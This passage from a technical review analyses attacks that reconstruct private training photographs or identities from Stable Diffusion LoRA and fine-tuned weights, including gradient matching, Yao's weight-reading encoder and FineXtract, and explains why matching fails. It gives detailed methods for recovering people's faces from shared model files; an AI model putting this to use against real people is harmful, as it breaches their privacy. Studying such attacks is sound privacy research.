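The number κ sets the strength of the penalty. Once training has converged, the gradient of L is zero, so

θ = −(1/κ) Σᵢ ℓᵢ′ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ),

where ℓᵢ′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output for image i. The attacker does not know these derivatives and replaces each factor with an unknown λᵢ. The attack then minimises

‖θ − Σᵢ λᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)‖²

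over the images and the λᵢ.

The earlier one-weight model with the target 1 and the loss ½(wx − 1)² shows how this works. With a penalty of ½w², training converges where

x(wx − 1) + w = 0.

For the private input x = 2, this gives w = 0.4. An attacker who sees this weight and knows the target and the penalty can solve 0.4x² − x + 0.4 = 0, which has the solutions 2 and 0.5. The attacker does not need the learning rate, the number of steps or the starting weight. But an input of 0.5 would have led to the same weight, so the attacker cannot tell which solution is right. If training had stopped early, at w = 0.3, the calculation would have given 3 and about 0.33, which are both wrong.

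In Buzaglo and colleagues' experiments, the attack worked best on small training sets. They recovered all ten training images from sufficiently wide networks trained on ten images, but at most 8% from networks of the same type trained on 500. DreamBooth's three to six photographs should therefore suit the attack. But the networks in Buzaglo and colleagues' experiments had only a few layers and no shortcut connections, and they had trained for very many iterations.

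On Yao's faces, the attack had a recognition accuracy of 0.013 and a CLIP-I of 0.68. At other learning rates, its recognition accuracy was at most 0.031. On objects, it had a CLIP-I of 0.80 and a DINO similarity of 0.77, both slightly higher than the replay attack's.

Yao chose this attack because it allows for squared error, but its main assumption does not hold for these models. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01, weight decay shrinks the weights by one part in a million per step, or 0.1% over all 1,000 steps. That is too little to bring them near the balance that the formula describes. AdamW also applies weight decay separately from its rescaled gradient, so its weights would settle at a different balance even after much longer training. The attack's failure was therefore predictable, and it is little evidence either way about whether the weights contain the face.

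Adam may also make such attacks harder in general. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) adapted the attack to three optimisers and tested it on small classifiers. In their main experiments, networks leaked most after training with the newer optimiser Muon, less after plain gradient descent, and least after Adam, where most reconstructions were unrecognisable. They explain that Adam's version of the condition depends only on which weights are largest in size and on their signs. Their theory covers classifiers trained almost to perfection, so it does not directly apply to Yao's models.

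### Doubts about attacks on final weights

Even when such attacks work, the attacker may not be able to tell real training images from false ones. In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) ran Buzaglo and colleagues' attack on a small classifier from different starting images. When they started with CIFAR-10 photographs that were not in the training set, the attack mostly returned those photographs and recovered only one training image. When they started with carefully scaled random noise, it recovered some training images but also produced at least one realistic picture that did not closely match any training image. An attacker could not have identified that picture as false.

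Runkel and colleagues also tested an attack closer to Yao's first baseline. The attack trains a network on the dummy images to convergence, compares the final weights with the observed ones, and adjusts the images. The table shows the squared distance between the two sets of weights for a network with one hidden layer.

| Starting images | Squared distance | Final images |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.00006 | Noise |
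| True training images | 0.0017 | Close to the training images |
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 0.0064 | The starting images |

Pure noise reproduced the weights more closely than the nearly correct images did. A small distance between weights therefore does not prove that an attacker has found the training data, at least for such small networks.

In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that false solutions can be unavoidable for two-layer ReLU networks that exactly satisfy Haim and colleagues' condition. If two images switch on the same neurons, their gradients differ in proportion to the difference between the images. One can therefore replace a training image x with share λ by two images, x + v and x − v, each with share λ/2. Their contributions add up to the original one as long as both images switch on the same neurons as x and stay in the same class.

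The change v can be arbitrarily large if it points in a direction in which every training image is zero, such as a corner pixel that is always black. Infinitely many false training sets then satisfy the condition, and some of them are arbitrarily far from the real one. Haim and colleagues had written that it was not entirely clear why their search found real images, since nothing guarantees a unique solution.

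Refael and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the attacker needs to know something about the data. They trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin and started the attack from points at various distances. All runs ended with nearly the same value of the attack's objective, between 330 and 332, but the recovered points were further from the real ones when the attack started at the wrong distance. They also trained networks on CIFAR images after adding a constant to every pixel. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions showed only vague traces of a few images, and with a shift of 5, the attack failed entirely.

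These results show that much of the attacks' success comes from knowing the range of pixel values. Every attacker knows that range for ordinary photographs, so the results do not make such photographs safe. The attacks also have some theoretical support. According to *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026), an earlier method provably recovers an entire dataset from networks trained with squared error, in the limit of infinite width. Refael and colleagues object that the proof also requires all the data to lie exactly on a sphere. The proofs, whether of success or failure, do not cover a network like Stable Diffusion.

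### Weaknesses of Yao's test

Yao's replay attack takes a lot of computing time. It replays 1,000 training steps for each of 100,000 adjustments, or 100 million steps per attack. At DreamBooth's original speed of about five minutes per thousand steps, the replays for a single face would take 347 days on one graphics processor, not counting the backward pass through each replay.

Yao must also have attacked many faces. Each attack produces one picture, so an accuracy of 0.010 requires about a hundred attacks, because one success among fewer would give a higher accuracy. With full replays, the main test on faces would have taken one processor almost a century, and Yao repeated the test at three other learning rates.

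The paper doesn't mention this computational demand or a way around it. Yao almost certainly simplified the replay, and the result depends heavily on how. With small classifiers trained for 100 steps, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered most of the photographs using a full replay, but almost none when they treated the whole update as one gradient. If Yao took a similar shortcut, the attack would probably have failed even if a full replay could have succeeded.

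It is also unclear whether the attacker knew the random values from which the LoRA matrices started. Yao points out that the encoder does not need them, but a replay does. If the replay starts from different values, even the true photographs will not produce the final matrices that the attacker is trying to match.

The paper does not mention an image prior either. Yao says only that the attack minimises the difference between the updates, so the attack may have lacked the smoothness penalty, cosine distance and gradient signs that Geiping and colleagues used. The penalty had little effect on small images in 2020. But Badiya and colleagues argue that a strong prior, such as an image generator, helps with LoRA, where a search from random noise can more easily end at a wrong image.

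Yao's attacker could have used Stable Diffusion itself as the generator. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a small diffusion model, attacks that first searched through the finished model worked, while those that started from random pixels failed even with the true noise and timestep. Yao tested matching without this search, a version that had failed on a much easier problem.

The failure is hard to diagnose because Yao omits two details. Yao ran 100,000 adjustments to make sure the difference between the updates converged, but does not report its final value. A value close to zero would mean the wrong face fits the weights, as noise did in Runkel and colleagues' experiment, while a large value would mean the search got stuck. Yao also does not explain how the dummy input became the final picture. The CLIP scores suggest the pictures looked like faces, which would be surprising for a search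 from noise without a prior. Yao may have given the recovered token embeddings to the fine-tuned model and let it generate the picture.

Yao posted the paper in September 2024 as its only author, and nobody seems to have repeated the test. The paper is about the encoder, so an error in the baseline could have gone unnoticed, but the gap between 1% and 99% is too large to attribute to chance or a badly chosen learning rate. The test is good evidence that a straightforward adaptation of the 2020 attack does not recover faces from such files, though it does little to rule out other forms of matching.

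Yao attributes the failure to the fine-tuning process, which is more complicated than training a classifier and involves many elements the attacker does not know, such as the class images. According to Yao, the attack therefore cannot correctly compute the gradients it needs to improve the dummy input. The paper does not test this explanation. One test would be to give the attacker the missing elements one at a time, as Scheliga and colleagues did with the dropout masks.

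## Recovering the same faces without matching updates

Matching recovered unrelated faces from the LoRA files, but the files still held enough information to produce the right ones. Two other attacks extract such information by using the fine-tuned model to generate the images. Yao's encoder computes an input that makes the model generate an image of the private person, while FineXtract steers the model towards near-copies of its training images.

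### Networks that read other networks' weights

Yao's encoder has a precursor in an attack on image classifiers. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) assumes that the attacker knows the training algorithm and every training image except one. The attacker adds a substitute image to the known ones, trains a classifier on them, and repeats this thousands of times with different substitutes. The attacker then trains a second network, the reconstructor, to take each classifier's weights and output the substitute image used to train it. Finally, the attacker gives the reconstructor the victim's weights to reconstruct the missing image.

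For logistic regression and similar simple models, the attacker can recover the missing record without a reconstructor. Once such a model has fully converged, the gradients of all its training records add up to zero, apart from a known penalty term. The missing record's gradient is therefore minus the sum of the others, and the attacker can recover the record from it by division, as with a fully connected layer.

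The reconstructor worked well on small classifiers. Its mean squared error was 0.0089 on handwritten digits and 0.0049 on CIFAR-10 photographs. The most similar image the attacker already had gave much larger errors, 0.0232 and 0.0291, so the reconstructor must have got its additional detail from the weights. The attacker had to train about 8,000 example classifiers for digits and 10,000 for photographs to beat this baseline.

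The method does not scale easily. The CIFAR-10 classifier had about 55,000 weights, and its reconstructor already had 226 million. Yao considered the 1.6 million numbers in a LoRA file far too many to feed into a single fully connected layer.

The attack also failed when the attacker did not know the random weights from which training had started. The errors rose to 0.0695 and 0.0931, far worse than guessing the most similar known image. Balle and colleagues then trained five million example digit classifiers, with 500 different starting points for each substitute image, but this did not help. The result seems discouraging for attacks on LoRA files, whose A matrices also start at unknown random values, though the attacker does know the base model, which is the same in every run and contains nearly all the weights.

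### How Yao's encoder works

Yao's encoder takes the LoRA matrices and outputs an embedding instead of an image. The attacker gives the fine-tuned model this embedding in place of the text prompt's embedding, and the model generates an image from fresh noise as usual. The attacker needs neither the trigger word nor the starting values of the LoRA matrices.

Each of the 128 LoRA matrices goes through its own small convolutional network, which turns it into a vector. These vectors, together with the number of fine-tuning steps, go into a pre-trained CLIP text encoder in place of words. Yao keeps CLIP's weights frozen, except for its position embeddings. The last layers output a mean and a variance, and the encoder draws the final embedding from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

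The attacker trains the encoder in advance on public pictures of the same kind of subject, such as pictures of the 5,000 people from CelebA-HQ.

1. Take photographs of one public person and start fine-tuning the base model on them.
2. After each fine-tuning step, give the encoder the current LoRA matrices and the number of steps so far. It returns an embedding.
3. Add new noise to the photographs and let the partly fine-tuned model predict this noise, with the embedding in place of the caption.
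4. Adjust the encoder to reduce the prediction error, while leaving the diffusion model as it is.
5. After a random number of steps, at most 1,000, reset the diffusion model and continue with another person.

The encoder thus learns from the ordinary denoising loss,

L = ‖ε − ε_θ′(zₜ, t, E(Δθ, s))‖²,

where E is the encoder, s is the number of fine-tuning steps so far, Δθ is the LoRA update at that point, and θ′ are the resulting weights. The loss is low if the embedding helps the model recognise whose photographs lie under the noise.

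Yao adjusted the encoder after every fine-tuning step, so 100,000 adjustments required simulating only 100,000 steps. If each adjustment had required a complete run of 1,000 steps, the total would have been 100 million, as many as a full replay attack on a single face. At DreamBooth's original speed, 100,000 steps take about eight hours, not counting the time to train the encoder itself. Attacking a new file then requires running the encoder once and generating one picture.

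### How well it recovers faces

The face recogniser assigned 99% of the encoder's pictures to the right person, the same share as with the trigger word. The CLIP-I scores were 0.87 and 0.88. Yao repeated the test with Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a different text encoder and so required a new attack encoder. Recognition accuracy was 97% with the attack encoder and 98% with the trigger word.

For objects, Yao trained the encoder on ImageNet and tested it on the DreamBooth dataset. The DINO similarity was 0.86, versus 0.88 with the trigger word. The reconstructed toy duck was slightly distorted but recognisable.

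These new pictures show the right subject but do not copy the private photographs. The attacker cannot choose the pose or the background. The people in CelebA-HQ are also celebrities, whose pictures may have been in Stable Diffusion's original training data, so a test on people with few pictures online would be more convincing.

Yao also changed or removed parts of the encoder to see which ones mattered.

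| Version of the encoder | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete, with all 128 matrices | 0.99 |
| First 96 matrices | 0.96 |
| First 64 matrices | 0.91 |
| First 32 matrices | 0.88 |
| One fixed embedding instead of a mean and variance | 0.83 |
| Without the frozen CLIP model | 0.65 |
| Linear layers instead of convolutions | 0.45 |
| Trained to reproduce the caption's embedding | 0.23 |

A quarter of the matrices is enough for 88%, so the information must be heavily repeated across many layers. Someone trying to hide a face by deleting matrices would have to delete most of them.

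In the version in the last row, the encoder had to predict the text embedding of the secret caption. It soon did this well on its training examples but failed on new people. The successful encoder's embeddings did not reliably move closer to the captions' embeddings during training. Yao concludes that many different embeddings make the model draw the same face, so an attacker can recover the face without learning the trigger word.

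### Whether the encoder reads the face itself

The fine-tuned model can already generate images of the private person, so the encoder may only need to find an embedding that makes it do so, without encoding what the person looks like. The small number of training examples suggests this. Yao's fine-tuning runs averaged 500 steps, so 100,000 steps amount to only about 200 runs. If Yao followed the published procedure exactly, the encoder was trained on at most about 200 of the 5,000 people, which seems very few for learning to reconstruct any stranger's face from 1.6 million numbers.

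Research on predicting facial features from LoRA weights also fits this explanation. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict attributes of the faces used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random LoRA file with the attribute above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. A convolutional network that read the raw LoRA matrices reached only 0.61.

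Han and colleagues explain that many pairs of matrices describe the same update. For any invertible matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA,

so two files can contain entirely different numbers and still change the model in exactly the same way. When they first converted every update to a standard form that does not depend on G, the AUROC rose to 0.90. The weights therefore do contain information about the face, but it is hard to read from the raw matrices. Yao's encoder reads the raw matrices with convolutions and still reaches 99%, which is easier to understand if it mainly has to find a suitable embedding.

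But the encoder must extract some information from each file, because a version given only a single matrix did no better than chance. If one embedding worked for every fine-tuned model, that version could have learned it. Yao could have settled more of this by giving the fine-tuned model a plain prompt such as "a face", or an embedding computed from another person's file, but the paper reports neither test.

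Face LoRAs also appear to be organised by appearance, which would help any encoder generalise. *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) studies a public collection of about 65,000 LoRAs, each fine-tuned on one synthetic face. Adding a single direction to the raw weights could make the person in the generated picture gradually go bald while the rest of the face stayed the same. Sampling new points in a space learned from these weights produced new, realistic people. These LoRAs had rank 1, where G is a single number, so the ambiguity that Han and colleagues describe is much smaller than at Yao's rank of 16.

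### Steering the model towards its training images

*Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (Wu, Zhang and Wu, 2025) presents FineXtract, an attack that aims to recover the training images themselves. It compares the base and fine-tuned models' predictions for the same noisy picture, without training a network. The difference between them comes from fine-tuning, so exaggerating it should push the picture further towards the fine-tuning images.

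To work out how far to exaggerate, Wu and colleagues treat the fine-tuned model as a blend. Let p(x) be the probability that the base model generates an image x, p′(x) the same for the fine-tuned model, and q(x) the distribution of the fine-tuning images. They assume that

p′(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as fine-tuning continues. A diffusion model's noise prediction is proportional to the slope of the log-probability, so after taking logarithms the predictions blend in the same way. Solving for the prediction that belongs to q gives

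ε_q = ε_tuned + (w − 1)(ε_tuned − ε_base), with w = 1/λ.

Suppose λ is 1/3, so w is 3. If the base model predicts 0.5 for the noise at some pixel and the fine-tuned model predicts 0.6, the attack uses 0.6 + 2 · 0.1 = 0.8. An attacker does not know λ and has to choose w by experiment. If w is too low, the guidance is weak, and if it is too high, the pictures become unrealistic.

When the attacker knows the caption, the fine-tuned model receives it and the base model doesn't. The difference then includes the effect of the caption as well as that of fine-tuning. (Wu and colleagues also add a small correction term.)

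A single generated picture may still be far from any training image, so the attack generates 50 pictures for every training image and looks for groups of similar pictures.

1. Compare all pairs of generated pictures with SSCD, a network designed to detect copied images.
2. Link two pictures if their similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. Raise the threshold until the number of groups in which all pictures are linked to each other equals the number of training images.
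4. From each group, keep the picture that is most similar to the others.

Generating one picture takes about 3.5 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. For a model fine-tuned on five photographs, the attacker needs 250 pictures, which take about 15 minutes to generate.

### How many images FineXtract recovers

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on 30 objects from the DreamBooth dataset and on ten paintings by each of 20 painters. They also attacked ten Hugging Face models whose owners had published the training images. A training image counts as extracted if its SSCD similarity to one of the attack's outputs exceeds 0.7 (strict) or 0.6 (loose). The attacker knew the captions. In the table, "full" means that fine-tuning changed the whole denoising network.

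| Fine-tuning images | Full, strict | Full, loose | LoRA, strict | LoRA, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 25% | 45% | 4% | 18% |
| Paintings | 6% | 22% | 1% | 5% |
| Public models | 13% | 38% | 2% | 11% |

The paper's summary gives a success rate of about 20% in most cases. This roughly fits the results for full fine-tuning at the loose threshold, but the strict rate for LoRA files never exceeds 4%. The guidance still clearly helps, since an attack that uses only the fine-tuned model, comparing its predictions with and without the caption, extracted 15% of the objects from fully fine-tuned models and 1% from LoRA files at the strict threshold.

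The gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA on the public models may partly reflect the number of training images. Wu and colleagues give details for six of the ten models. The three fully fine-tuned ones had five or six images each, while the three LoRAs had 14 to 138. In a separate test on paintings, extraction was harder with a large training set.

The attack fails without a caption. Wu and colleagues tested this with models fully fine-tuned on the work of four painters. At the loose threshold, they extracted 35% of the paintings with the full caption and none with an empty one.

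An attacker can recover part of the caption from the weights, though. The caption's embedding enters the denoising network through linear layers. If the caption is a single word with embedding e, each gradient of such a layer has the form δeᵀ, and so does their sum. The attacker can multiply the change in the layer by each candidate word's embedding, and the right word gives the largest result if all embeddings have the same norm. Real captions have several words, and Adam distorts the sum, so Wu and colleagues combine about 20 layers and search for a short phrase that approximately fits them.

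Wu and colleagues recovered "henri paintings matisse" from a model fine-tuned with the caption "art style of Fauvism henri matisse". With such three-word phrases, FineXtract extracted 15% of the paintings. The recovery is less reliable for long captions, and it assumes that fine-tuning left the text encoder unchanged, but fine-tuning changed it in Yao's experiments. The examples are also names of famous painters. Wu and colleagues did not try to recover a random trigger word, and their captions for objects contained only phrases an attacker could guess, such as "a dog".

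### Identity or copies

The 99% for Yao's encoder and the 4% for FineXtract on LoRA files are not directly comparable, because Yao counts any picture of the right person as a success, while Wu and colleagues require a close match to a particular training image. Yao's criterion is enough for someone who only wants to know whose face a file was trained on, but an artist who wants to prove that somebody used a particular painting needs a near-copy. Wu and colleagues present their attack partly as a tool for such artists.

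Each attack also has its own requirements that matching does not. Yao's attacker must have public pictures of the same kind of subject and train the encoder on a large number of example updates. The encoder has a separate small network for each LoRA matrix, so it works with only one base model and one arrangement of LoRA matrices. FineXtract works without example models, but it needs the caption or a good guess at it, the number of training images, and many generated samples. An attacker might be able to combine the two by giving FineXtract the encoder's embedding in place of the caption, but neither paper reports trying this.

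### What else LoRA weights reveal

An attacker can estimate the number of training images from a LoRA's weights. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) found that LoRAs trained on fewer images have larger weights, probably because the model overfits to them sooner. Their method computes the singular values of each layer's matrices, which measure how much a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. For each layer, it finds the closest match among LoRAs whose number of training images is known, then takes the most common number across layers as its estimate.

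For sets of one to six images, the estimated size was off by 0.36 images on average and exactly right 69% of the time. This required the attacker to train 90 example LoRAs. Salama and colleagues also tested six sizes between 1 and 50 images, and their method picked the right size 86% of the time.

A LoRA's weights also reveal what kind of subject it depicts. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine et al., July 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute proposed using this to find LoRAs made for generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM), since a platform cannot lawfully or safely test such a file by generating pictures with it. They worked only with harmless substitutes, training 957 LoRAs on seven kinds of subjects, including birds, textures and synthetic faces of different ages. A simple classifier told the seven kinds apart with an AUROC of 0.976.

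The classifier looks only at the strongest direction in each layer's update. Africa and colleagues explain this choice with a simplified update of the form

ΔW = γ w aᵀ,

where a detects the cue for the subject, such as a trigger word, w is what the layer then adds to the picture's internal representation, and γ is the strength. Someone who picks another trigger word changes a. But w has to stay roughly the same if the LoRA is still to draw the same subject, so the classifier reads w.

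One test used 60 LoRAs that had learned faces of a certain age only in connection with a trigger word. The AUROC for the three age groups fell from 1.00 to 0.83, but it was still 0.96 for children, the group that matters most here. A secret trigger word therefore does not hide the type of subject from someone who examines the weights.

Africa and colleagues also surveyed 63,288 LoRAs on a large hosting platform. About 69% were for FLUX, a newer family of image generators, and only 4% were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Yao tested the encoder only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, so an attacker would have to train new encoders for most of the LoRAs that people share today. The institute's classifier gave similar results on FLUX after retraining, so an encoder could plausibly recover faces there too.

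## Why matching fails on fine-tuned diffusion models

Yao's attack on LoRA files failed, and it differs from the successful attacks in so many ways that there are at least seven possible causes. The table compares it with the attacks by Geiping and colleagues on a large classifier, by Badiya and colleagues on a classifier with ordinary LoRA, and by Huang and colleagues on a small diffusion model.

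| Victim model | Numbers observed | Training steps | Noise and timestep | Image prior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | About 60 million | 1 | Not used in training | Smoothness penalty | Some photographs recognisable |
| Vision transformer with LoRA | About 3.5 million | 1 | Not used in training | Image generator | Poor (15.8 decibels) |
| Small diffusion model | Full gradient | 1 | Known | None | No face (SSIM 0.30 to 0.39) |
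| Small diffusion model | Full gradient | 1 | Known | The finished model | Almost exact (SSIM 0.91) |
| Small diffusion model | Full gradient | 1 | Unknown | The finished model | Almost exact by eye |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with LoRA | About 1.6 million | 1,000 | Unknown | None described | Right person in 1% of cases |

The last two rows differ in the number of steps, the share of the weights that the attacker sees, and the image prior. Stable Diffusion also adds captions, class images and latents. The comparison alone therefore cannot show which of these differences made the attack fail, but other evidence makes some much more likely causes than others.

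### Unknown noise and timesteps

Stable Diffusion adds its training noise to latents instead of pixels. According to *stable diffusion v1 4*, the hosting company DeepInfra's copy of the model's documentation, the encoder divides an image's height and width by 8 and outputs four channels. A 512 × 512 photograph becomes 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 values, and every training step draws one noise value for each.

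Yao doesn't report the batch size. If each step used one private photograph and one class image, the attacker faces the following numbers.

| Quantity | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Latents of three to six private photographs | 49,152 to 98,304 |
| Noise added to the private photographs in 1,000 steps | 16.4 million |
| Noise added to the class images in 1,000 steps | 16.4 million |
| Latents of the 200 class images | 3.3 million |
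| Numbers in the LoRA file | 1.6 million |

The noise on the private photographs alone has ten times as many values as the LoRA file. The photographs themselves make up less than 0.3% of the unknowns. Larger models add more unknowns. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026) reports that SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, has 4 × 128 × 128 latents for a 1,024-pixel picture, which means four times as much noise per step.

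This count shows that the LoRA file alone is not enough to work out all the unknowns. The photographs may still be recoverable, because an attacker has no use for the noise and may not need to recover it.

A small model shows why. It predicts the noise as half its noisy input plus a bias, which starts at 0. The noisy input is 0.8x + 0.6e, where x is the private input and e the noise. The prediction is then 0.4x + 0.3e, and the gradient for the bias is

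−2(e − 0.4x − 0.3e) = 0.8x − 1.4e.

Let x = 1. If the client takes one step and draws e = 0.5, the gradient is 0.1. An attacker who wrongly assumes e = −0.5 solves 0.8x + 0.7 = 0.1 and gets x = −0.75.

Now suppose the client takes 1,000 steps, drawing new noise each time, and the steps are so small that the weights hardly change. The average gradient is 0.8x minus 1.4 times the average of the noise. The average of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution typically differs from zero by about 0.03. The attacker can treat this average as zero, divide the average gradient by 0.8, and get x with a typical error of about 0.06, without learning any of the noise values.

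In general, the part of the update that depends only on the photographs grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random part grows with the square root of that number. Varying timesteps average out in the same way. With three to six photographs, each one gets roughly 170 to 330 of the 1,000 steps. The averaging also mixes the photographs, so I expect features they share, such as the face, to come through more clearly than any one photograph's background.

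 Yao's encoder, which recovers the person but not the individual pictures, fits this expectation.

The count also treats every noise value as independent, although a computer generates them all from one starting number, the seed. An attacker who learned the seed and used the same software could reproduce every noise value.

The only direct evidence on matching with unknown noise comes from attacks on single gradients. Huang and colleagues report recovering large face images without knowing the noise or the timestep, so matching can sometimes work without them. For long training runs, an attacker could exploit the averaging over noise draws by simulating training on each guess with several sets of fresh noise and matching the average update. Nobody seems to have tried this on a diffusion model, and it would multiply the already enormous amount of computation the attack needs.

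### Many steps, AdamW and clipping

Long training alone does not prevent matching from working, as Dimitrov and colleagues showed by replaying 100 steps on small classifiers. With LoRA, Badiya and colleagues raised the PSNR by 2.27 to 2.75 decibels by replaying the client's two to eight steps instead of treating them as one. Any shortcut in Yao's replay therefore probably weakened the attack.

Averaging still happens with AdamW, which also divides each weight's recent average gradient by the typical size of that weight's gradients. In the example with the bias, the average gradient is 0.8 and the typical size is √(0.8² + 1.4²), or about 1.6, so the bias moves by roughly half the learning rate per step. For x = 2 it would move by about three quarters of the learning rate. The total movement therefore still depends on x, and an attacker who knows the optimiser's settings can account for the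 rescaling.

Gradient clipping is unlikely to be why matching fails, since it shortens a long gradient without changing its direction. Over many steps, clipping changes how much each step contributes to the update, but an attacker can apply the same clipping when replaying the training. In a single-step test on a LoRA classifier, Badiya and colleagues limited the gradient's length to 4, and the SSIM of their strongest attack fell only from 0.79 to 0.77.

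### Low-rank updates and their random start

Yao writes that LoRA reduced the number of trainable weights from over 86 million to 1.6 million. The first figure is probably a slip for 860 million, the size *Image Generation Models* (2026) lists for the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.4. The larger figure also fits Yao's statement that LoRA trains less than 1% of the weights, since 1.6 million is 0.2% of 860 million but 1.9% of 86 million. The attacker therefore probably sees a much smaller share of the possible update than the paper's weight counts suggest.

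The LoRA file still has 16 to 33 numbers for every latent value of the private photographs. Badiya and colleagues had a much higher ratio, about 1,100 gradient values for every pixel value of a small picture at rank 128, but their reconstructions from ordinary LoRA were still poor. Low rank is therefore a plausible cause of Yao's failure.

Low rank severely limits what any one matrix reveals. The highest-resolution attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 treat the 64 × 64 positions of the latent as 4,096 tokens, but at rank 16 the matrix A has only 16 rows, however long the training lasts. Several layers together carry more, so the file as a whole still contains information about the face. Sami and colleagues combined gradients from several layers for this reason, and Yao's encoder worked with 32 matrices but not with one.

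The random starting values of A cause a separate problem because they affect B's first gradient, GAᵀ. If the full matrix's gradient G is (3, 1) and A starts at (1, 0), B's gradient is 3. An attacker who assumes that A started at (0, 1) computes 1, even with the right photographs.

The final A, which is in the file, could serve as a guess for the starting A. At Yao's learning rate of 0.0001, 1,000 AdamW steps can move an entry by roughly 0.1 at most, and by much less if the steps mostly cancel. Under the standard initialisation that Badiya and colleagues describe, the entries for a layer with 768 inputs start between −0.036 and 0.036, so the guess could be good or nearly useless, depending on how far A moved.

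Yao drew new starting values for every fine-tuning run, including those used to train the encoder, so the encoder had to learn to handle the variation, whereas a replay has no such training.

### The caption and the class images

The caption adds little to the number of unknowns. The attack searches for the caption's token embeddings, a few vectors of 768 numbers each, rather than trying each of the almost four quadrillion possible trigger words of the length Yao used.

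A wrong caption can still spoil the match. Yao notes that changing the trigger word changes the update, even when the photographs are the same. A replay therefore requires finding a caption that produces the same weights, while the encoder does not. It is unclear how much this hurts reconstruction. Badiya and colleagues also tested their attack on SigLIP, a model trained to match images with text, but they assumed that the attacker knew the text.

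The class images are probably less of an obstacle than Yao suggests. The attacker cannot know which 200 pictures the user generated, but can generate 200 similar ones, because the base model is public and the prompt, such as "A face", is easy to guess. If the effect of the exact choice of pictures averages out like the noise, these substitutes would work almost as well. One could check this by fine-tuning the model twice on the same photographs, with a different set of class images each time, and comparing the updates.

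### Compression into latents

Compression leaves the attacker fewer values to recover. A 512 × 512 colour photograph has 786,432 values, 48 times as many as its latent. The latent has a third as many values as each of the 128 × 128 faces that Huang and colleagues recovered almost exactly. The attacker can search for the latent and use the public decoder to turn it into a picture.

The encoder discards some fine detail, but the latents must retain the face, because the model was fine-tuned on them alone and still generates a recognisable picture of the person.

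Compression may make the search less stable, since a slightly wrong latent could decode into an unrealistic picture, and a smoothness penalty designed for pixels may not suit latents. Yao does not say whether the attack adjusted pixels or latents.

### Searching without a strong prior

The best-supported cause is the lack of a generator to serve as an image prior. Matching failed without one even in the easiest setting that Huang and colleagues tested, so Yao's attack would probably have failed even without the other obstacles.

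Even a prior might not have been enough. In Badiya and colleagues' tests with ordinary LoRA, an attack that used an image generator did little better than one without. A generator limits the search to realistic pictures, but the update must still contain enough information to identify the right one.

A fair test of matching should use the base model as the generator. The fine-tuned model already contains the private face, so searching it might find the face even if comparing updates contributed nothing.

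### Whether the gradients can be calculated

Yao attributes the failure to necessary gradients that "cannot be correctly calculated and back-propagated toward dummy inputs". Taken literally, this is wrong, because the image encoder, the addition of noise, the denoising network, clipping and AdamW all have derivatives almost everywhere. Converting words into embeddings is not differentiable, but Yao avoided that step by searching for the embeddings directly.

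Memory does not rule out the calculation either. The 1.6 million LoRA numbers and AdamW's two running averages for each take up about 19 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Storing them for all 1,000 steps takes about 19 gigabytes, and the software can recompute everything else one step at a time. Rounding errors might build up, and computing time remains a serious obstacle, but the derivatives can still be computed in principle.

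The attacker doesn't know the random draws. In the one-step example, the attacker who assumed the wrong noise used the correct derivative, 0.8, but still got −0.75 instead of 1. The software correctly differentiated a replay that didn't match the actual training run. Yao is therefore right that the uncertain elements matter, but they cause errors in the replay rather than in its derivatives.

### Three kinds of failure

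Matching can fail because the update lacks the information needed to reconstruct the training data, because several inputs match the update equally well, or because the optimiser cannot minimise the matching objective. Each cause needs a different remedy.

If the update contains no usable information about the private photographs, no attack on it can succeed. But it must contain what the base model needs to draw the person's face, because the trigger word is a random string unrelated to anyone's appearance, yet it makes the fine-tuned model draw the right face. The exact pose and background of each photograph may well be lost.

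An update can contain information about the training picture even if wrong pictures match it equally well. Unknown noise makes such false matches more likely, because an attacker who can choose the noise freely can make almost any picture fit. In the example with 1,000 steps and an average gradient of 0.8, the wrong guess x = 3 fits perfectly if the noise averaged 1.14. That average is 36 standard deviations from zero, so no client would ever draw such noise. An attack could reject this guess by penalising improbable noise, but not by comparing updates alone.

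Matching can fail even when the training image fits the update best, because the slope of the objective at the starting image does not lead the optimiser to it. A better starting image, optimiser or distance measure could then make the attack work. The adapted attacks on the small diffusion model seem to have failed this way, since the same pixel search succeeded when it started from a face close to the right one.

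Valadi and colleagues found signs of both false matches and unhelpful slopes in image classifiers, but they interpret both as evidence that the gradients lack information. That interpretation is too strong for fine-tuned diffusion models, because a different attack recovers the face from the same weights.

### Experiments that would tell them apart

A fairly quick test would show whether comparing updates can identify the right person at all. The researcher fine-tunes the base model 20 times on the true photographs and 20 times on photographs of strangers, with new random draws each time, and measures how far each update is from the observed one. At DreamBooth's original speed of five minutes per run, the 40 runs take less than three and a half hours. Comparing the products BA is best, since different pairs of matrices B and A can describe the same change.

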